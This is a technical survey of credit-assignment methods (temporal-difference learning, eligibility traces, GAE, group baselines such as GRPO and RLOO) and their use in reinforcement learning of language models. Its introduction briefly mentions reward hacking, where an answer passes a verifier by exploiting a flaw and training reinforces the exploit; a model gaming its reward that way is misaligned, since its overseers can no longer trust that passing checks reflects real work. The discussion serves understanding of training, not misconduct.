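# Classical credit-assignment methods in deep reinforcement learning and their use in training language models

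## Credit assignment and the language-model setting

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which of many actions produced a later reward. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Marvin Minsky posed the problem in 1961, writing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". For example, a program that wins a chess game in sixty moves receives only one number at the end, so it can't tell from the reward which moves won the game. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gathered six later restatements of Minsky's problem. They describe it in similar words, but the field had no agreed mathematical definition of credit. Researchers usually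 substitute a prediction of how much reward will follow the action.

Researchers developed most of the classical methods on games and simulated control tasks. Temporal-difference learning compares successive predictions of future reward. Eligibility traces keep a decaying record of recent actions, so that a later prediction error can still update their estimated values. Reward redistribution moves a delayed reward back to the actions that led to it. Hindsight credit assignment estimates how likely an earlier action was, given the outcome. Counterfactual baselines compare the action taken with the alternatives.

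Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning. For reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, the model writes out a solution, a program checks the final answer, and the reward is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This is called a verifiable reward because a rule or test computes it from the finished answer. The solution may be thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, but it receives only this one reward. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, counted 56 credit-assignment methods for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026. The choice of method affects safety as well as efficiency. When an answer passes the check by exploiting a flaw in it, which is a form of reward hacking, the credit rule (the formula that turns the outcome into a number for each token) determines how strongly training reinforces the tokens that make up the exploit.

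### States, values and advantages

A reinforcement-learning problem has states, which describe the current situation, and actions, from which the program picks one at each moment. The policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in state s. After every action the program receives a reward and moves to a new state. The return from time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the distant ones:

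Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The value V(s) is the expected return when the policy acts from state s onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the program first takes action a in s and only then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Since V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's choices, the advantages in any one state average to zero.

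Text generation fits this scheme closely. The state is the prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far), and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because it only appends that token to the prefix. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) presents the standard form of this token-level process, in which every token receives a reward of zero except the last, which receives the reward R for the whole answer. Many training setups add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which puts small rewards on the intermediate tokens, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many developers who train on verifiable rewards switch the penalty off. The rest of this derivation omits it.

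The same textbook reports that nearly all language-model implementations also omit discounting, setting γ to 1, because the quality of the finished answer matters more than how early a good token appears. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a 1,000-token answer would be worth about 0.00004 at the first token, so early tokens would get almost no credit for the result.

### The policy gradient

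Let θ stand for the model's parameters, x for a prompt and y for an answer. Training should raise the expected reward J(θ), which for one prompt is the sum over all possible answers of π(y | x) R(x, y). The parameters enter only through the probabilities; the verifier does not depend on them. Differentiating therefore gives the sum of ∇π(y | x) R(x, y). No one can evaluate a sum over all possible texts, but the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns it into an average over answers that the model itself writes:

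∇J = E[ R ∇log π(y | x) ]

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient splits into one term per token:

∇J = E[ Σₜ R ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

This is the policy gradient. ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes token aₜ more likely after prefix sₜ, and its coefficient sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the coefficient is negative. REINFORCE (Williams, 1992), the oldest algorithm of the family, samples answers and averages this expression over them. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the true gradient of expected reward.

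The number in front of each token need not be R. If one fixes a prefix and a token and averages over everything that might follow, R averages to Q(sₜ, aₜ), so putting Q in its place leaves the expected gradient alone. One may also subtract a baseline b from the reward, provided that b meets a condition: given the prefix, it must be independent of the current token. The proof takes two lines. Independence lets the average of a product split into a product of averages,

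E[ b ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) | sₜ ] = E[ b | sₜ ] · E[ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) | sₜ ]

and the second factor is zero, because

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The token probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, so subtracting the same baseline b from every token's weight leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. With b = V(sₜ) and Q in place of R, each token's weight is its advantage, Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ).

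Textbook statements often require that the baseline depend on the state alone. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, use the more general condition above, and it admits a good deal. A baseline may draw on a reference solution that the model never sees, or on other answers to the same prompt together with their rewards. It may not draw on later tokens of the same answer or on the verifier's verdict on it, since both can depend on the current token. (The condition is sufficient for an unbiased gradient, though not strictly necessary.)

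A baseline that depends on the chosen token can prevent learning. If the baseline is the value of the next prefix, V(sₜ₊₁), the difference R − V(sₜ₊₁) averages to zero after every possible token, so the expected gradient is zero. V(sₜ₊₁) is a better-informed prediction of the reward than V(sₜ), but it already includes the token's effect on the expected reward, and subtracting it removes that effect.

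Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, trace this variance to two causes. The gradient of an answer is a sum with one random term per token, so its variance grows with length as in a random walk, and a single final reward multiplies that sum. A baseline shrinks the multiplier. For a prompt that the model solves nine times in ten, the mean squared multiplier is 0.9 without a baseline and 0.09 with a baseline of 0.9. The value of the prefix is a good baseline but not quite the best one. The baseline that minimizes variance is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared norm of the gradient it multiplies. It equals the value only when the reward and the squared norm are uncorrelated.

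### Value changes along an answer

In most reinforcement-learning problems Q and V are separate things to estimate. In text they collapse into one. The current token brings no reward and leads with certainty to one next prefix, so its action value is the value of that prefix:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁), and so A(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The last token fits the pattern if the value of a finished answer is simply its reward. The advantage of a token is then the amount by which it changed the model's chance of success. The same holds for a longer span, such as one line of a derivation, treated as a single action (a step). Adding up the changes along a whole answer cancels every intermediate value and leaves

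Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) = R − V(s₀)

where s₀ is the bare prompt. Exact credit therefore has a fixed budget. A correct answer to a prompt that the model solves half the time has 0.5 to share out, however many tokens it contains, and a token can receive more only if others receive less.

A correct answer to such a prompt might have four steps. The first restates the problem, which doesn't change the model's chance of success. The second finds the right substitution, after which nine in ten continuations would succeed. The third makes a sign error, after which only three in ten would. The fourth corrects the error and reaches the right answer.

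| Step | Value before | Value after | Value change | Reward minus a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2. Finds the substitution | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3. Makes a sign error | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| 4. Repairs it and finishes | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | +0.5 |

The value changes necessarily add up to 0.5. The most widely used methods assign credit as in the last column, where the mistake gets the same positive credit as the insight and the repair.

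### Group baselines and clipping

A simple way to estimate V(s₀) is to sample several answers to the same prompt and average their rewards. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and used for R1, subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each answer. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought to language models, subtracts the average reward of the other answers only. Both methods then weight every token of an answer by the result. If four of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives each token of a correct answer a weight of 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, and RLOO gives it 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.

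RLOO meets the independence condition, because the other answers know nothing of the current token. GRPO breaks it slightly, since each answer's own reward enters its baseline. The breach is harmless: for a group of K answers the GRPO number is always (K − 1)/K times the RLOO number, here seven eighths, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference. (GRPO as published also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and by the length of each answer. Those divisions do alter the average gradient, and the argument here concerns GRPO without them.)

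When the answers in a prompt's group are all right or all wrong, each has an advantage of zero. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that such prompts contribute nothing to the gradient, so the model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the method that GRPO simplifies, uses a learned critic, a second network that predicts values, to compute a separate baseline for each prefix. Both methods also use clipping, which is unrelated to credit assignment. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch, and after the first step the model differs from the one that generated the answers. PPO multiplies each token's credit by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and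 sets the gradient to zero once that ratio has moved more than a set margin ε in the direction the credit pushes it. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about seven billion parameters on human preferences and found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time and that removing it did no harm.

When a batch is stale, correcting each token by its own ratio alone biases the gradient, as *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows. The exact correction would also multiply in the ratios of all earlier tokens. Leaving them out improves stability, however, because the full product can become very large. If each of 1,000 tokens had become just 1% more likely, it would be about 21,000. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the omission has no effect.

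### Noisy, but right on average

It is tempting to conclude from the table that uniform credit teaches the model to make sign errors. On average it does not. Take the baseline to be V(s₀). The number that uniform credit gives to token t is then the whole sum of value changes, which splits in three:

R − V(s₀) = (changes before token t) + A(sₜ, aₜ) + (changes after token t)

For the sign error, the equation is 0.5 = 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.7. The changes before the token depend only on the prefix, so by the baseline theorem they don't affect the expected gradient. The changes after it average to zero whichever token the model chose, because the value after that token is already the expected reward, so later rises and falls cancel when weighted by their probability. Only the token's advantage, −0.6, contributes to the expected gradient, and the 0.4 and 0.7 are noise from other parts of the answer.

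Counting cases gives the same result. Among answers that share the first two steps and then make the sign error, three in ten end up correct, like the successful answer in the table, and receive +0.5. The other seven in ten fail and receive −0.5, so the average is −0.2. Across all continuations after those two steps, nine in ten succeed and the average is +0.4. The error's true advantage is the difference between these averages, −0.6, so training makes the error less likely.

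Mishra and colleagues describe uniform credit as a fundamental failure of credit assignment, a description that needs some qualification. Their theorem that every token in an answer receives the same number is correct. But their derivation treats R − V(s₀) as the advantage itself, when it is only a very noisy estimate of it. As *SeeUPO* (2026) correctly notes, group-relative numbers are biased estimates of the advantage, but without discounting they yield an unbiased gradient. The same distinction applies to Mishra and colleagues' claim that GRPO becomes increasingly biased in tasks with intermediate rewards. The error they compute consists of rewards already received and the value of the current state, both fixed before the next action, so it does not affect the expected gradient either.

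Uniform credit is a noisy estimate of each token's advantage. Value changes at different tokens are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the variance of the reward, which cannot exceed 0.25 when the reward is 0 or 1. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, the root-mean-square advantage per token is therefore at most about 0.005. Uniform credit gives every token plus or minus 0.5 on a prompt the model solves half the time, which is about 100 times larger. In real answers, the signal is concentrated in a few places. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated step advantages on a set of competition mathematics problems and found that most steps had little or none. A method that located the few steps that matter could in principle reach the same average gradient from far fewer answers. This possible saving is the whole case for finer credit in this setting, and it depends on the methods estimating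 values well enough.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that an answer with one reward at the end is better treated as a single action than as a series of token-level actions, and their version of REINFORCE treats it that way. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, it matched or slightly beat a per-token version with a learned baseline, with win rates of 70.7% against 70.4% on summaries, and 37.9% against 36.4% and 55.3% against 52.3% on two dialogue tests. Answers in the second dialogue test averaged fewer than 50 tokens. With so few tokens there is little noise to remove, so the result is weak evidence about answers several hundred times as long.

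### What decides which methods transfer

The first difference between language models and the problems researchers built the classical methods for is sequence length. Zhang puts typical answers at around 500 tokens for grade-school arithmetic and between 10,000 and 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 on the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Models that act as agents, calling tools over dozens of turns, reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. Any quantity that decays by a fixed factor per token becomes negligible long before it spans sequences of this length.

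The number of possible actions is also far larger than in most games. Ahmadian and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary that size, a method that evaluates every alternative at every position of a 10,000-token answer would need 320 million estimates. In practice, the model assigns very little probability to nearly all of these alternatives. After the first token, about 60% of the probability was on the most likely token and more than 90% was on the top 16.

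That concentration comes from pretraining, which also lets the model succeed some of the time from the start. A randomly initialised network would never write a correct proof, so every reward would be zero and no credit rule could help. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the old reports of unmanageable variance came from weak starting points, and that language models therefore have little need for variance reduction. Their experiments support this for short answers. Li and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on long reasoning and saw runs improve for hundreds of steps, then collapse as the gradient suddenly surged. They attribute the collapse to variance, so a strong initial policy apparently does not cancel the effect of length.

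When a language model generates text, each state is a prefix that contains its entire history. The value of a prefix is therefore well defined as long as the model is only writing text, though this may not hold when an agent has altered a web page or a file system. It also means that two different texts never lead to the same prefix. In chess, different orders of moves can reach the same position, so games with either order improve a single estimate of its value. In text, almost no long prefix occurs twice in training, so the averaging that makes uniform credit workable has to happen across similar prefixes, through the model's shared parameters. And because a later prefix records every earlier token, a method that infers an earlier action from a later state has nothing left to infer.

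Unlike most simulated environments, text lets a trainer restart from any point in an answer by feeding the stored prefix back to the model and sampling new continuations. The average reward of these continuations estimates the value at that point without a critic. Zhang cautions that re-feeding the text does not restore the exact internal state of the original generation or undo anything an agent has done to the outside world.

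## Temporal-difference errors, lambda-returns and eligibility traces

Restarting from a prefix requires fresh samples for every value it estimates. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the episodes already collected, moving each prediction towards the next one. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) illustrates this with a weather forecast. On Monday, a forecaster predicts a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. Conventional learning waits until Saturday and corrects both forecasts using the actual weather. TD learning raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program learned in this way, adjusting its evaluation of each board position using its evaluation of the next.

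### The TD(0) update

The simplest version, TD(0), keeps an estimate V(s) for every state. After each move it computes the TD error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new information:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

A final state has value zero because no reward follows it. Monte Carlo learning, the conventional alternative, uses the same update with the observed return Gₜ in place of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁).

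Sutton's test problem was a random walk along seven states in a row, A to G. Every walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. Ending at G gives a reward of 1 and ending at A gives 0, so the value of a state is the probability of finishing at G. Each inner state's value is the average of its two neighbours' values, so the values rise in equal steps from 1/6 at B to 5/6 at F. The learner is given none of this information and starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every inner state.

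Suppose the first walk runs D, C, D, E, F, G, with α = 0.1 and no discounting. The first four moves are between states valued at 0.5, so their TD errors are zero. The last move has an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and TD(0) raises F to 0.55. Monte Carlo learning compares every visited state with the final reward of 1. It raises C, E and F to 0.55 and D, which the walk visited twice, to 0.6. The change to C is in the wrong direction, since C's true value is 1/3. TD(0) leaves C at 0.5, but it does not yet raise E either. If the same walk happens again, the move from E to F has an error of 0.05 and E rises to 0.505, so information about the reward travels back one state per repetition.

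Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and presented each set repeatedly until the estimates stopped changing. TD(0) ended with the lowest average error and Monte Carlo learning with the highest. The gap was modest. The journal's later *Erratum* plots all the results on an axis from 0.19 to 0.25. The ranking was surprising because Monte Carlo learning provably fits the observed outcomes best, but fitting ten walks closely also means fitting their random variation. Sutton proved that TD(0), under repeated presentation, converges to the values that would be correct if the observed frequencies of each move were the true probabilities. These values predict new walks better.

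### Bias, variance and speed

Bootstrapping means using one estimate as the target for another. It lowers variance because the target depends on the randomness of a single move instead of the whole remaining episode. From D, the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 1/4. If the neighbouring values are correct, the TD target is 1/3 or 2/3, which gives a variance of 1/36. However, bootstrapping also introduces bias. At the start of training the estimate for F is 0.5 instead of 5/6, so every update of E towards F uses a target that is too low. The observed return is unbiased because the true value is defined as its average.

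A second example from Sutton shows why a prediction can be a better learning target than the actual outcome. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game, a position never seen before leads to this bad position, but the player still wins. Monte Carlo learning counts the new position as a win. TD learning gives it a value near 0.1, which is a sounder estimate because the luck came later in the game. Sutton notes that this reasoning fails if the player always wins from the bad position after reaching it through the new one, since TD learning then discards an informative outcome. This can happen only if the state description omits something relevant about the past.

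TD learning also has an advantage in speed because, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, the TD target is available at once, while the return requires the whole episode. Pignatelli and colleagues add that in some environments episodes are so long that limits on computation and memory rule out full returns and make bootstrapping necessary. Neither point matters much with verifiable rewards, because the verifier scores only finished answers and the trainer has to wait for the end anyway. Until then every reward is zero, and a critic that starts with equal values everywhere produces TD errors of zero up to the last token, as in the first random walk.

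### Between one step and the whole episode

There are intermediate targets. The n-step return uses n observed rewards and then bootstraps:

Gₜ(n) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1 it is the TD target, and once n reaches the end of the episode it is the full return. The lambda-return averages all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each additional step:

Gₜ(λ) = (1 − λ) [ Gₜ(1) + λGₜ(2) + λ²Gₜ(3) + … ]

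The factor 1 − λ makes the weights add up to 1. In an episode that ends, every n-step return that would run past the end equals the full return, so the full return has all the remaining weight. Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0), and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo learning.

Computing a lambda-return means looking ahead from each state to everything that follows, which is why textbooks call it the forward view. The backward view reaches the same result by looking back, with an eligibility trace e(s) for each state. At every move, all traces shrink by the factor γλ and the trace of the current state rises by 1. The new TD error then updates every state in proportion to its trace:

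V(s) ← V(s) + α δₜ e(s)

A recently visited state receives most of the error and a distant one very little.

Suppose a random walk goes straight from D through E and F to G, and the current estimates are 0.5 for D, 0.6 for E and 0.8 for F. Let λ = 0.5 and γ = 1. The three TD errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. For D, the one-step return is 0.6, the two-step return is 0.8 and the full return is 1, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The lambda-return is their weighted average, 0.75, which is 0.25 above the current estimate. In the backward view, D receives the first error in full, half of the second and a quarter of the third, for a total of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25.

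| State | Lambda-return | Forward: lambda-return minus value | Backward: from error 0.1 | From error 0.2 (E to F) | From error 0.2 (F to G) | Backward total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| F | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The totals, each multiplied by α, agree for any episode. Adding up successive TD errors cancels the intermediate values, so that

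Gₜ(n) − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹δₜ₊ₙ₋₁

The error δₜ₊ₗ, which occurs l moves later, appears in every n-step return with n greater than l, and the weights of those returns add up to λˡ. Averaging therefore gives

Gₜ(λ) − V(sₜ) = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ

The forward view adds up the later errors for each state, while the backward view distributes each error over the earlier states. Both weight the same state-error pairs by (γλ)ˡ, so their total updates are equal when learning is offline, meaning that the estimates change only at the end of the episode. If the estimates change after every move, later errors are computed from altered values and the two views agree only approximately.

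When Sutton repeated the random-walk experiment with a single pass through each training set, the best λ was about 0.3. TD(0) did worse because it carries information back to earlier states slowly, and eligibility traces speed this up. Monte Carlo learning again did worst.

### Generalized advantage estimation

So far λ has served to learn values. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, used the same formula to credit actions when they trained simulated robots to run and to stand up. Their estimate of the advantage of action aₜ is the lambda-return minus the critic's value:

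Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

This is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO normally uses to compute credit. At λ = 0 the credit is the TD error alone, which equals the true advantage on average if the critic is right. At λ = 1 it is the return minus V(sₜ). The critic then serves only as a baseline that depends on the prefix, so the gradient is unbiased however bad the critic is. A λ below 1 introduces bias wherever the critic is wrong. A discount γ below 1 biases the gradient even with a perfect critic, and Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ. They consider bias more serious than variance because more samples reduce variance but not bias, and bias can make training settle on a poor policy.

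We can also interpret GAE as reward shaping, which adds to each reward the change in some function of the state. If that function is the critic, the shaped reward is the TD error. At λ = 1, the shaped rewards add up to the original return minus a baseline, so the expected policy gradient is unchanged. A smaller λ discounts the shaped rewards more steeply, which gives nearby changes in value more weight relative to distant ones.

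Only changes in value enter this credit. *Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) trained a critic to predict only the difference in value between two states, and PPO with this critic performed competitively with standard PPO on 49 Atari games. In text, however, a constant error in the critic can matter at the end of the answer. If a critic overrates every unfinished prefix by 0.1, the TD errors between prefixes are correct, but the last one, R − V, is too low by 0.1. At λ = 0 only the token that ends the answer receives this penalty, so training favours longer answers, whereas at λ = 1 every token receives it equally and it has no effect on the expected gradient.

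The policy gradient with GAE can also take the backward form. Written out, it is a double sum over tokens and later errors:

Σₜ Âₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) = Σₜ Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Collecting the terms that share a TD error, with u = t + l for its position, gives

Σᵤ δᵤ eᵤ, where eᵤ = ∇log π(aᵤ | sᵤ) + γλeᵤ₋₁

The trace eᵤ is now a decaying sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of all tokens so far. Each TD error multiplies this trace, so a rise in value makes the recent tokens more likely and a fall makes them less likely. In *GRPO-λ*, Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) prove this identity for language models and build a method without a critic on it. In *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend it to stale batches, where each gradient in the trace also carries PPO's probability ratio. They conclude that PPO without clipping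 is an eligibility-trace method of the kind Kimura and Kobayashi proposed in 1998. Pignatelli and colleagues object to the decay because it assigns credit by recency, so when a remote action decided the outcome, the irrelevant actions just before the reward get more of the credit. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the final error receives about 0.6% of it.

### Credit in the four-step example

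The correct four-step answer had prefix values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 1. With an exact critic, no discounting and each step treated as one action, GAE assigns the following credit.

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 2. Finds the substitution | +0.4 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 3. Makes a sign error | −0.6 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
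| 4. Repairs it and finishes | +0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

At λ = 0, a step's credit equals the true change in value. As λ grows, the repair in step 4 offsets more of the blame for the sign error in step 3, and above λ = 6/7 the error receives positive credit. At λ = 1, a step's credit is 1 − V if the answer is correct and 0 − V if it is wrong. Because V is a probability, no step of a correct answer can receive negative credit, and no step of a wrong answer can receive positive credit.

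With λ = 1, the estimated advantage of the sign error is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 in the seven in ten answers that fail after making it, and 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 in the three that succeed. These estimates average to the true advantage, −0.6. If the critic is exact, λ = 1 is therefore right on average, while λ = 0 is right every time.

Now suppose the critic still predicts 0.9 after the sign error in step 3. At λ = 0, the error receives no blame, however many answers the trainer samples. The fall in value appears one step later, when the answers fail more often than predicted, and there it acts only as a baseline for step 4. At λ = 0.5, the sign error receives half of its proper blame on average, −0.3. At λ = 1, it receives all of it, because the observed outcomes replace the mistaken prediction. The choice of λ therefore depends on how well the critic can learn these values. In this respect, text differs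 from the problems on which TD learning has succeeded.

### Mazes and trees

*The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus and Olah, 2019) uses a grid maze to show the benefit of bootstrapping. If two walks cross at a square and then part, Monte Carlo learning credits the early part of each walk only with that walk's own ending. TD learning gives the shared square a single value that reflects both endings and passes it back along both approaches. In effect, it averages over four paths, including two that join the start of one walk to the end of the other. Joining paths this way also helps a program learn from data that a different policy produced, because it can reweight single moves instead of whole episodes. But AIhub's *RL without TD learning* (2025) judged that no algorithm for such data had yet scaled well to complex, long tasks.

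Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out how large the gain is. Their introductory example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to one checkout page. Monte Carlo learning estimates each version's value from its own sales. TD learning multiplies each version's click rate by a checkout purchase rate estimated from the visitors of all 100 versions. If each version has 1,000 visitors, of whom 5% click, and 10% of those buy, Monte Carlo learning relies on about five sales per version and has a typical error of about 45%. TD learning relies on 50 clicks per version and 500 sales overall, and its error is about 14%.

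Their theorem covers any problem with finitely many states and a separate value estimate for each. With enough data, the mean squared error of TD learning divided by that of Monte Carlo learning equals a coefficient that depends on how often later states are reached through the state being estimated, s. For each state that can follow s, some fraction of visits come after a visit to s, and the coefficient is a weighted average of these fractions. It is close to 0 when most visits to the later states come from elsewhere, which makes TD learning much more accurate than Monte Carlo learning, and it is 1 when all of them come through s, which makes the two methods equally accurate.

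In a problem that Cheikhi and Russo simulated, with 120 layers of five states each, TD learning estimated state values with about one-fifth the squared error of Monte Carlo estimation. It did up to 100 times better at estimating the difference in value between two states, which is what credit assignment needs. Once two paths reach a common state, TD learning uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels in the subtraction and only the steps before the paths meet add noise. The benefit shrank when the paths met later, and the two methods produced identical estimates when the paths met only at the very end.

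Each prefix contains its whole history, so prefixes form a tree whose branches never rejoin. Every answer that reaches a prefix has passed through all the earlier prefixes on its branch, which makes both the fraction in the theorem and the coefficient 1 for every later state. For example, suppose four answers pass through a prefix. Three continue with one token, and two of those succeed. The fourth continues with another token and fails. Monte Carlo learning gives the prefix a value of 2/4. TD learning weights the values of the two branches by the share of answers that take each one and gets the same number, 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0. Cheikhi and Russo make the same point about their shop example, where the advantage of TD learning disappears if the state at checkout also records which page the visitor saw. The risk in Sutton's game example also disappears, because a state that records its whole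 history omits nothing relevant.

A table of values would be useless for assigning credit in text. Suppose we sample eight answers to a prompt, four of them correct, and they all diverge at the same early token. The table gives the prefix before that token a value of 0.5, and gives every later prefix the final reward of its answer. Every later TD error is therefore zero, and the token where the answers happened to diverge receives all the credit.

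Bootstrapping can still help if the critic network generalises across prefixes. Two different derivations may reach the same equation, and a critic that represents this shared equation can give both prefixes similar values. Bootstrapping then carries evidence from one derivation to the other, much as it does between paths that cross in a maze. But a network trained on final outcomes also generalises across such prefixes, so the additional gain from bootstrapping is uncertain. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a learner should decide which parts of the past to forget.

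Generalisation can also make a network treat prefixes as similar when their values differ. Greydanus and Olah illustrate this by adding a long barrier to their grid, so that squares close together on the map can be many steps apart. A learner that averages over nearby squares then makes bad estimates with either method, but TD learning amplifies the errors because it uses those estimates as targets for others. They suggest starting with λ near 1, while the network still confuses states, and lowering it as training proceeds. In text, prefixes with very different values can differ by a single character. The derivation with the sign error succeeds three times in ten, while the almost identical one without it succeeds nine times in ten. A critic that gives both a value of 0.9 overvalues the one with the error, and bootstrapping passes the inflated value back to earlier prefixes.

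## Learned critics in language-model training

Temporal-difference errors are useful only if the value predictions used to compute them are accurate, and in text a network has to make those predictions for prefixes it has never seen. Developers usually build this network, the critic, from a copy of the language model by replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with a small value head, which outputs one number at each position. A language model processes text from left to right, so each number depends only on the prefix ending at that position. A single pass over a finished answer therefore gives a value for every prefix in it.

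The simplest training target is the final reward. Training reduces the squared error, summed over all prefixes of an answer:

Σₜ (V(sₜ) − R)²

Each reward is 0 or 1, but the critic's error is smallest when it predicts the average reward. If three in ten continuations of a prefix succeed, that average is 0.3. The critic's training target can be the observed reward or a λ-return, which replaces part of the observed reward with the critic's own later predictions. PPO therefore has two λ settings, one for the critic's target and one for the credit used to update the policy. Standard practice is to set both to the same value, usually 0.95.

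Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRIVY TO THE FOIL* that a critic has to do two difficult things at once. It must judge whether the reasoning so far is on the way to a correct solution, which is close to the task the model itself is still learning. For example, to tell whether a half-filled sudoku grid can still be completed, the critic has to solve much of the puzzle. It must also predict what the model will do next, which changes with every update.

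Group baselines avoid these problems. With eight answers to a prompt, the average reward of the other seven estimates the prompt's value without any training, with a standard error of at most 0.19. Group baselines can also need less hardware. In one set of experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues, the group-baseline runs used two eight-GPU machines and the critic runs used four. They attribute the move away from critics to this extra hardware and to the better results of group methods when the critic fits poorly. Kazemnejad and colleagues had also found value networks unreliable when they checked them against fresh continuations. But the evidence against critics came from a narrow range of settings. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's report on long answers compares PPO only at λ = 0.95 and λ = 1.

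Besides giving every token the same credit, group baselines slow training down, because it must wait for the slowest answer in each group.

### The collapse of PPO on long answers

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) investigated why PPO failed on long reasoning. The ByteDance team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with standard PPO settings. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and the scores on AIME problems fell. The verifier did not reward answers for being short, so the cause had to be in how PPO assigned credit.

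One cause was that developers often initialised the critic from a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. A reward model learns to score only at the last token, and it tends to give lower scores the more of the answer is missing. When it is used as a critic, its values therefore rise as the answer proceeds, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The TD errors are then positive on average, and GAE adds them up over the rest of the answer. Yuan and colleagues measured a strong correlation between a token's position and its advantage, with the earliest tokens receiving the most credit. They conclude that the model came to favour early tokens and therefore stopped sooner.

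The last step of this explanation is incomplete, since a bonus that depends only on position is a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The token that ends the answer is a more likely cause. If the critic underrates unfinished answers, continuing leads to another underrated prefix, while stopping leads to the actual reward. Stopping therefore earns a bonus, which is largest early in the answer, where the critic underrates most. A critic that overrates every unfinished prefix has the opposite effect and favours longer answers.

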